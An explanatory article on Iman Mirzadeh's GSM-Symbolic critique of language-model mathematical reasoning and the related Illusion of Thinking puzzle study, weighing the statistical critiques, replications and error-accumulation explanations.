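# Iman Mirzadeh's GSM-Symbolic critique of mathematical reasoning in large language models

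## Who is Iman Mirzadeh, and how does GSM-Symbolic test reasoning?

Iman Mirzadeh is a machine learning researcher at Apple who studies how well large language models reason and how to make them more efficient. He took his first degree at the University of Tehran and then, from 2018 to 2022, a doctorate at Washington State University. His dissertation was on continual learning, which means training a neural network on one task after another without it forgetting what it learned before. In 2021 he was an intern at DeepMind under Mehrdad Farajtabar. He has worked at Apple since May 2023, and his CV, whose latest entries date from 2025, lists him as a senior machine learning researcher there. Several of his Apple papers are on efficient inference, which means running a trained model with less memory and computation. He is the lead author of *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which he wrote with Keivan Alizadeh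 and colleagues, and joint first author with Parshin Shojaee of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tests models on puzzles. Farajtabar is the last-named author of both papers, which argue that high scores overstate the models' ability to reason.

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Nobody programs the rules of arithmetic into it. A correct answer to a maths question doesn't show whether the model used a general method learned from the many solutions in its training data or reproduced the answer to the same question, or a similar one, in that data.

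### GSM8K and the trouble with a public test

GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, became one of the most popular tests of mathematical ability in language models. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write the problems and told them to explain their working in ordinary language. The set has about 8,800 problems, of which 1,319 are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, which is 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

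The models of 2021 did poorly on this test. Cobbe and colleagues roughly extrapolated from the results of ordinary training on the GPT-3 family that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to solve 80% of the problems. Their largest model had less than one 50,000th of that number.

Progress came much sooner, and part of it came from chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that one of their smaller models dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to give the final answer straight away. For *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), researchers wrote eight worked examples by hand and put them before the question so that the model would show its own working. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account of the field, puts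 the gain on GSM8K at 16% to 47%, and adds that the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helps on many problems. By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 95% of the test correctly.

A model can learn to reproduce solution steps just as it can learn to reproduce answers, so a chain of thought is not proof that it has reasoned. GSM8K has been on the open web since 2021, and much training data comes from the web, so models may have been trained on its questions. The presence of test questions in training data, called data contamination, inflates a model's score.

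Contamination is hard to measure. One approach is to write a new test of the same kind, as the data company Scale AI did with GSM1K. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, reports that some leading models did about as well on the new questions as on the old, while certain Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to have larger gaps, which is consistent with prior exposure but does not rule out other causes.

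*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found more direct signs when it tested four models for traces of GSM8K. On its measure, the small open model Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 78.1%, against 1.3% for a comparison model, Pythia-1.4B. The signal vanished in every model when the paper redefined the arithmetic operators in the questions but otherwise kept the wording the same. This is good evidence that the models had stored some of the test's text. It is less clear how many correct answers they owed to it, since a model may have stored a question and also be able to solve it.

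A leak also doesn't have to be word for word. For *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), researchers deliberately mixed 660 of the test questions into the training data of three open models, verbatim in one experiment and reworded with the same numbers and answers in another. A search for matching text would find the verbatim questions but could easily miss the reworded ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues start from this weakness. A fixed public test gives one score for one set of questions. If a model gets 87 out of 100, we can't tell from the score which of those 87 questions it worked out and which it had already seen. The tester also can't change one feature of a question, such as its numbers, and see the effect. GSM8K is still in use, however. *Mimir* (2026), for instance, compares models of up to nine billion parameters on it.

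### What the paper means by reasoning

The 2024 version of GSM-Symbolic did not explicitly define reasoning, a strange omission for a paper on whether models reason. In the version that appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) defined logical reasoning as the process by which an agent, human or machine, "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal".

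The key word in this definition is "novel". Someone who recites a memorised solution or copies the steps of a similar exercise goes through logical steps in a sense, but is not reasoning under this definition. The authors relate the idea to established ones in AI research, such as length generalisation (applying known steps to larger inputs) and the ability to break a problem into smaller ones and combine the partial solutions.

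The definition fits their test a little awkwardly. In its basic form, GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in a question but keeps the method of solution. A model that had learned the steps from the original question could do very well by repeating them with the new numbers, without reaching any goal that was new in their sense. So a high score would not establish reasoning as they define it. A low score is more informative, because it would suggest that the model has trouble applying even familiar steps to new values.

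Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that current models do not reason and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They call this pattern matching. On their account, a model matches a problem to the most similar material in its training data and can match fairly abstract sequences of steps, which goes beyond memorising words but falls short of formal reasoning. They cite earlier work in support, including a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that models perform better on tests when the relevant terms occur more often in the training data.

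Changing the names in a problem can help separate the two accounts, because a model that has worked out a method should do equally well whether the problem is about Sophie or Maria. In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues state this expectation strictly: a true reasoner who answers the original question correctly will answer every renamed version correctly, and one who fails the original will fail them all. They admit that this is an ideal and that people make mistakes, though they think people would make very few on problems this simple.

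### From one question to fifty

Mirzadeh and colleagues chose 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and made each into a template, a word problem with variables in place of its names and numbers. They wanted near-identical questions to see what happens when only those details change. Cobbe and colleagues had instead avoided problems that share a template, so that each test question would be new to a model trained on the training questions.

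One of the originals is about Sophie, who has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62, and the solver has to find how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. In the template Sophie can have any name from a list, and the nephew can be a cousin or a brother. The three starting quantities x, y and z each lie between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. One condition ties them together:

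x + y + z + answer = total

A program keeps only the combinations of values that satisfy the condition and fills them into both the question and the worked solution, so each new problem comes with its correct answer. Other templates need other conditions, commonly divisibility, because a school problem of this kind should have a whole-number answer.

The researchers used several checks to catch faulty templates. Software checked that none of the original values remained in the template, that those values satisfied its conditions, and that they produced the original answer. The researchers then read ten random samples from every template. After running all the models, they manually reviewed again any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, in case the question itself was faulty.

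Mirzadeh and colleagues say they kept the number ranges close to the original values to test logic rather than arithmetic, but had to widen them slightly to get enough valid combinations. The change is more than slight in Sophie's question, where the original total of 62 and answer of 14 both lie below the template's ranges, so every generated version has a larger total and a larger answer than the original. Across the benchmark, three-digit answers are more common than in GSM8K, and shorter answers are less common.

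To test whether harder arithmetic mattered, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two of the models they tested, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium, arithmetic problems without a story, at least 1,000 for each operation and answer length. Both models were nearly perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits, and also very accurate at multiplication and division. Harder arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain much for those two models, though it may explain more for the weakest models in the study.

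Each template yields 50 instances, for a total of 5,000 questions. The researchers arranged them into 50 sets of 100, with one instance of every template in each set. Each model therefore gets 50 scores on versions of the same test that differ in names and numbers. The spread of those scores shows how much the result depends on details that don't affect the method of solution. If a model's score on the 100 original questions is well above most of the 50, contamination could explain the gap, but the new questions may also be somewhat harder. To help narrow down the cause, the researchers also made versions that change only the names and versions that change only the numbers.

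Mirzadeh and his colleagues tested 25 models. Twenty-one were open models from the Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama 3 families, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. The two o1 models, then newly released, are reasoning models, which means reinforcement learning (training by reward) has taught them to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

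Every model's prompt consisted of an instruction to solve the questions step by step as an expert, followed by eight worked examples, normally from GSM8K, and then the question to be solved. The researchers used greedy decoding for every model except the two o1 models, which did not offer this setting. With greedy decoding, a model always outputs the most probable next piece of text, so it gives the same answer each time it receives the same question. For these models, differences between the fifty sets therefore come from changes in the questions, not from random variation in the output. For the o1 models, some of the variation may be random.

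### Making the questions longer

Changing a problem's names and numbers keeps its difficulty about the same. In a second group of tests, Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the difficulty by removing one clause from a template or adding one or two. They illustrate this with a problem about the price of a 60-minute phone call.

| Version | Price of the call | Cost of 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One clause removed (GSM-M1) | $0.60 a minute | 60 × 0.60 = $36 |
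| As it stands (GSM-Symbolic) | $0.60 a minute for 10 minutes, then $0.50 | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31 |
| One clause added (GSM-P1) | As above, but $0.30 a minute after minute 25 | 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24 |
| Two clauses added (GSM-P2) | As above, with 25% off any bill over $10 | 24 × 0.75 = $18 |

All the versions need the same school-level mathematics, but in the later ones the solver has to track more conditions and apply them in the right order. In the third version, for instance, the middle rate applies only to the 15 minutes between minute 10 and minute 25, so applying it to all of the remaining 50 minutes gives the wrong total.

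GSM-Symbolic mentions in a footnote that one more clause does not always mean exactly one more step. Here, the shortest version needs a single multiplication, the next needs four operations, counting the subtraction that gives the remaining 50 minutes, and the one after that needs seven. Even a solver who understood the problem perfectly but had a small chance of error at each operation would do worse on the longer versions, so a decline from one level to the next is not by itself a sign of pattern matching.

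A further variant, GSM-NoOp, adds to each problem a statement that looks relevant but is meant to have no bearing on the answer.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from these tests that the models' reasoning is fragile and "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logical reasoning. In the abstract they went further and hypothesized that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They doubted that more worked examples or further training on similar problems would easily fix this, and they called for research into systems that can reason formally.

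## Do the GSM-Symbolic results show that models were not reasoning?

The results show that many small models of 2024 were unreliable at school mathematics. They don't show that language models in general were not reasoning. The strongest models lost little when only the names and numbers changed, and much of their trouble with irrelevant statements may have come from ambiguous questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues report these scores, in per cent, for four of their 25 models:

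| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | One clause added (GSM-P1) | Two clauses added (GSM-P2) | Irrelevant statement added (GSM-NoOp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

The scores on the original questions come from a single set of 100. The others are averages over 50 sets.

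### New names and numbers

GPT-4o did almost as well on the new questions as on the originals, while Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, scored almost eight points lower. Scores also varied between sets of new questions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart.

When the researchers changed only the names, most models stayed close to their original scores. Changing the numbers lowered the scores more and spread them more widely, and changing both had the largest effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that names made any difference. They wrote that they would not expect this from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any schoolchildren.

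GSM-Symbolic reports that for 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the fifty new scores, and it offers data contamination as one explanation.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) disputed much of this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post that reanalyses the published scores. They argue that the variation is what anyone should expect. Suppose a model has a 79.1% chance of getting any given question right, which is Gemma2-9b-it's average. On some sets of 100 it will be lucky with the numbers it draws and on others unlucky. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical score lies from the average, is then

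√(100 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 4.1 points.

The paper reports 2.99 for this model, so its scores varied less than this simple account predicts, probably because some templates are easier than others. A model that always solved 79 of the templates and always failed the other 21 would score 79 on every set.

Mirzadeh and colleagues expect that steady pattern from a true reasoner, and in their reply to the critics they reject the comparison with chance. They give the example of a pupil who takes a test with ten primary school questions and ten high school questions. The pupil gets 50% because he can do the first ten and can't do the others, not because he has an even chance on each question. Unlike this pupil, Gemma2-9B sometimes failed a question with new names even when it had solved the original.

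The reply shows that the model was inconsistent, which its critics never denied. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a solver who reasons but occasionally miscopies a number would also fail the test. Neither side measured how often people make such slips.

### Were the drops larger than chance?

The original score is uncertain because it rests on only 100 questions. By the method Ivanova and colleagues use, a score of 87 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 79% to 92%. Gemma2-9b-it's 79.1% on the new questions falls just inside that range.

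They tested each model separately for a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the model were equally good at both kinds of question. They found none for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new questions (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model) and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better.

Two of those four cases may be due to an error in the published table. Several models appear in it twice, once as a base model and once as a version trained further to follow instructions. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scored 50 and 33 on the original questions, but the table gives both exactly 25.6 on GSM-Symbolic, with the same standard deviation. The two versions of Llama3-8b scored 61 and 74 on the original questions, and the table gives both 74.6 on GSM-Symbolic. Two such exact matches are unlikely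 to be chance when the models' original scores differ so much. If the base models' rows contain the scores of their tuned versions, Gemma-7b's drop from 50 to 25.6 and Llama3-8b's rise from 61 to 74.6 are not real.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different test, which found significant drops for most of the models they examined. It treats the original score as exact and checks only whether the average of the fifty new scores differs from it. An average of fifty scores is very precise, so even a modest gap looks significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, and they leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions. The critics have the better case, because the original 100 questions are a random sample from GSM8K and another sample would have given a somewhat different score.

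But a result that isn't significant can still be real, and Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a trend across models. They took seven models at a time, one from each family, to avoid counting closely related models as separate evidence. Chance alone would produce a decline like the one they saw about 2% of the time for the largest models and 4% for the smallest. They call this weak evidence that models do worse on the new questions.

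In 2026, another group of researchers reran 20 of the 21 open models and analyzed the results with a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model better suited to the data. It gives each of the 100 questions its own level of difficulty and estimates how much the odds of a correct answer change between a question and its variants. This method can detect a smaller drop because differences in difficulty between the questions no longer obscure it.

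Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in 20 tests, and after the researchers corrected for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. But 19 of the 20 models scored at least slightly lower on the variants than on the originals, so a small general decline is likely, even though the evidence for most individual models is weak.

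The rerun also supports the suspicion about the table. Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, so its collapse disappeared. Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, whereas the table shows a large gain. But many other scores changed too, by as much as 22 points on the original questions. The researchers suspect that the models' files had changed since 2024 or that small details of the prompt differed. If a detail as small as a trailing space can change a score that much, it is hard to conclude much from a five-point drop.

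### Larger numbers and other causes

If the decline is real, it could come from larger numbers, like those in the template about Sophie's toys. Ivanova and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from how well two models add numbers of different lengths. With GSM-Symbolic's ranges, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in Sophie's problem right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for ranges closer to the original values. That gap of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the model's whole 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which is better at arithmetic, the gap was only 0.8 points. These figures cover one template, and other templates may have used numbers closer to their originals.

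Mirzadeh and colleagues, however, checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For solutions with four equations, errors at those rates would make the model's accuracy a little over two percentage points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The actual drop was 7.9 points, so arithmetic probably explains part of the drop for this model, but not most of it.

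In the 2026 rerun, researchers examined the whole benchmark and found that the numbers in the new questions are generally larger than in the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. When the researchers allowed for this, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models that had shown one.

They also gave those eight models the same questions with differently written worked examples in the prompt, and the models reacted in different ways:

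- Phi-2's drop vanished when it could write a short Python program and leave the calculation to the computer. This suggests that it could set up the problems but stumbled over larger numbers.
- Gemma-2b's drop vanished when the examples began by listing the given quantities, as if the model had been losing track of which number belonged to which object.
- Llama3-8b often returned an empty answer when the examples followed an unfamiliar layout. It may have had trouble keeping to a format and solving a problem at the same time.
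- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a Mistral model for mathematics, lost accuracy only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not account for it. For these two the researchers could find no explanation except the replication of patterns from training.

These diagnoses are guesses based on the models' answers, since nobody looked inside the networks. Still, they count against a single conclusion about all language models. Pattern matching is the leading explanation for only two of the 20 models. The rerun also included no model above 27 billion parameters and none of OpenAI's.

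*MathRobust-LV* (2025) ruled out larger numbers as an explanation by changing the names and contexts in high school problems but not the quantities or answers. It tested 34 models. The smaller ones did 9–11% worse on the changed problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both versions. Small models therefore do seem to depend on wording in a way that arithmetic can't explain, but the best models of 2025 largely no longer did.

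### Longer questions

Adding clauses lowered accuracy far more than changing names and numbers did. With two more clauses, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 37.5%. Accuracy also fell faster with each added clause, and scores varied more. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret both results as signs that the models were searching for patterns that became harder to match.

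The greater variation is little evidence that the models were not reasoning, because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, it follows from the lower scores. Over 100 questions, a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly has a standard deviation of 3 points, and one with a 50% chance has a standard deviation of 5, whatever the cause of its mistakes.

The fall in accuracy on longer problems is harder to dismiss. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that longer problems give a model more chances to miscalculate. But 97.1% of the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote on the longest problems were correct. At that rate, even a solution with ten equations would be correct about three-quarters of the time, yet the model solved only 41.8% of these problems. Most of its failures must have had another cause, such as missing a condition or choosing the wrong operation. Those are failures of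 reasoning in the ordinary sense. They show that the model's ability declined quickly as problems got longer, which could happen with either a pattern matcher or a weak reasoner.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence of pattern matching. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, made from templates that were not in the test. The model became slightly better at such problems but worse at those with two added clauses. Putting solved one-clause problems into the prompt did not help with two-clause problems either. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest from this that more training data will not improve reasoning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a model with only 3.8 billion parameters.

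o1-preview is a counterexample in the same table. It scored 92.7% on the basic questions, 95.4% with one added clause and 94.0% with two, so it did no worse on the longer problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that o1-preview's results are very strong at every level of difficulty. Their argument that it shares the limits of the smaller models rests on GSM-NoOp.

### The small kiwis

In the best-known GSM-NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many does he have? The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

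Statements like this one lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and Phi-3-mini's by 67. The statistical objections don't apply here, because Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse with these statements added than on the original questions. They thought this was the most interesting result in the paper.

Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For instance, the models tend to treat a mention of a discount as multiplication, whatever the context. In another of their examples, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks what he should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year. The stated prices are current, so he owes $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

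The researchers then tried to help the models with better examples in the prompt. In one experiment, all eight worked examples were versions of the test question with different numbers and without the irrelevant statement. In another, the examples came from different GSM-NoOp questions, and their solutions ignored the irrelevant statement. Neither set of examples noticeably helped Llama3-8B or Phi-3, although some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions did much better with eight versions of the same question.

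Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of a deeper problem in how the models reason. But it fits poorly with their own account of the models as pattern matchers, because a model that had copied the steps of the eight examples in the prompt would have got the answer right. As Ivanova and colleagues remark, the result might suggest that the models struggle to match patterns, at least those in the prompt. Patterns learned in training may have influenced the models more than the eight examples did, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

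### Was the extra statement really irrelevant?

Some questions are less clear than the one about Liam. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3 "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. The question does present the donation as a condition, though, and a careful pupil might wonder why it is there.

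A replication in March 2026 tested whether such ambiguity explains the drop. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replicators made their own. They had Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant statement to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, with the paper's published examples as a guide. After they discarded malformed questions, 945 were left. Benjamin Sturgeon has published the audited questions on Hugging Face.

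On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same kind of drop as in the original paper. The replicators then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each added statement was irrelevant. It accepted only 117 of the 945 as irrelevant, including one that mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more of an item in a question about a smaller order. It rejected a remark that three of a player's baskets were actually worth two points, not three, which plausibly changes his total. On the 117 accepted questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

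GPT-4o's result matters most because the replicators used the version that was current when the paper came out, so later improvements can't explain why it did so well on the accepted questions. If those questions are a fair sample, GPT-4o in 2024 could already ignore clearly irrelevant statements.

It is doubtful that they are a fair sample. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the statements and often disagreed. One accepted 12% and the other 36%, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The loss was negligible with either judge's selection, which is reassuring. But both judges are language models, and a statement that one language model easily recognises as irrelevant is probably easy for others to ignore. The filter may therefore have removed the hard questions along with the ambiguous ones. The test also had only 117 questions, so it could miss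 a real loss of a few points, though not one of 30.

It is also uncertain how closely the machine-written statements resemble Apple's. The similar drop on the full set suggests a close resemblance, but a set with many faulty questions could produce the same drop for a different reason. The difference between a distracting question and a faulty one can be small. The kiwi question has one answer if taken literally, but school problems rarely mention a number that the solver doesn't need, so a reader may suppose that the small kiwis are there to be subtracted.

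The two sides are closer on this point than they seem. Mirzadeh and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned from problems in which every statement matters to the answer. When a model treats a new problem the same way, they call it pattern matching, while the replicators call it a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants. The replicators are plainly right about the baskets remark, but Mirzadeh and colleagues are right about Liam's bill. Only Apple can settle how many of the original questions are of each kind, by releasing them.

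## Do reasoning models fail once puzzles become complex enough?

The reasoning models of early 2025 failed once puzzles passed a certain size, but that size varied greatly with the puzzle and the model. In Tower of Hanoi, the best-known case, small errors that build up over a long answer explain much of the failure.

The first evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on puzzles instead of school mathematics. The researchers had also compared models with and without reasoning on established mathematics tests, but the results were hard to interpret. On MATH-500, an older test, the two kinds did about equally well when they could write the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The reasoning models did better on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American school competition, and had a larger lead on the 2025 questions.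 The lead may have grown because the newer questions need more reasoning, or because fewer of them had leaked into training data. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024 while the models did worse, which suggests leaks. Puzzles avoid some of this problem because researchers can make them larger without changing the rules.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. All the other disks must move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255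 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which can't travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

The other two puzzles are Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap places along a line, and Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

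A simulator checked every answer move by move. One illegal move made the answer wrong, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest. The researchers took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. None of the models could run programs.

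### How the models failed

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both scored close to zero, which the paper calls a collapse.

In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most models' accuracy collapsed at only three pairs, and the first illegal move came as early as the fourth crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always produced the 31 moves for five disks, yet it failed the 11-move river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models seldom encountered them in training.

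The models wrote out more thinking as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, although most of them had plenty of their thinking budget left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution procedure in the prompt. Carrying out a known procedure should be much easier than finding one, but the models collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. For Tower of Hanoi, this shows that the models have trouble carrying out the steps. Critics objected that the models already knew this famous procedure, so the prompt added nothing new. The researchers reply in an appendix to the revised paper that the same thing happened in Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But their procedure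 for Checker Jumping is to try every possible move and back up from dead ends. This search still leaves nearly all the work to the model, so the second result is weak evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

### Lawsen's joke and the objections that survive it

The most widely shared rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Lawsen (2025). Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, did most of the writing. According to the news site The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later said that it was a joke filled with errors and that its success had surprised him. One error, acknowledged in the corrected version, was the assumption that models write out the whole list of moves at every step of their thinking. Some of the rebuttal's objections are still sound, and the appendix to the revised Apple paper responds to them.

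In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a model can run out of tokens before it finishes listing the moves. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues originally tested more than 12 disks, but they dropped those sizes from the revised paper. The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,500 tokens. The revised paper also reports that the first wrong move at eight disks typically came near move 40 of 255 (elsewhere it says 50). Lawsen concedes in a corrected version of the critique that the collapse comes well before the limit.

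Models may instead cut long answers short by choice. The blogger Sean Goedecke found something similar when he gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that generating all 1,023 moves manually was impossible, and it began looking for a shortcut. It was mistaken, since the moves would have filled less than a sixth of the 64,000 tokens. Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI systems, considers the drop in thinking good judgement, The Decoder reports, because a list of thousands of moves would probably contain a mistake anyway. This plausibly explains why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles, but not why the answers they did write contained wrong moves.

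Lawsen is right about River Crossing. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original paper counted these cases as failures. The revised paper drops them, but says only that a four-seat boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure" from six pairs up. It does not say that the old cases were impossible. The main result still holds without them, because the three-pair puzzle has a solution and most models failed it.

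He also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding the minimum sequence is much harder than finding a valid one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

Another objection is that language models normally pick each token partly at random, so over hundreds of moves an unlucky pick could spoil the answer. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which amounts to the greedy decoding used for most models in GSM-Symbolic. The model still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsing at nine. So random picks are not the main cause, although a model without randomness still makes mistakes. The temperature-zero result is weak evidence, because each size of Tower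 of Hanoi has only one starting position and R1 therefore gives essentially one answer per size.

### Small errors in a long answer

Early mistakes rule out a lack of room, but they are just what a small, steady error rate would produce. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. Its first error should come, on average, at about move 100. Its chance of making 255 correct moves in a row is

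0.99<sup>255</sup> ≈ 0.08,

so it would fail the eight-disk puzzle 92% of the time even if it knew exactly how to solve it. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) make the same argument with a much better model. At 99.99% accuracy per move, it would still have only a 44% chance of getting through the 8,191 moves for 13 disks.

A constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results perfectly, though. A model that is 99% accurate per move would solve the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, likewise found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They propose that a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the preceding text, is always slightly off. These deviations add up over a long task, and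 the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which an error can push the answer. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>,

where c is the length of the task. The difference from a steady error rate is easiest to see in an example. Take a model that solves seven disks half the time, and count the moves as the length:

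| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with a steady error rate | Accuracy with accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 71% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 255 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.4% | 1% |

The scores in the last column start out near-perfect and then fall steeply, much like the collapse in the Apple paper, even though the imaginary model uses the same method throughout.

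Raju and Netrapalli tested the idea on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and usually collected 200 answers for each value of c. They shuffled the disk labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and they supplied a rule that gives the disk to move at every step. The rule uses the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form, counting from the right. For example, move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models didn't have to work out a plan, but their accuracy collapsed as c grew, following the predicted curve.

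A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit the data even if the proposed mechanism is wrong, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model switched between methods for numbers of different lengths, because the formula worked once they told it to use a single method. Still, their results show that a seemingly sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost the ability to reason at that size.

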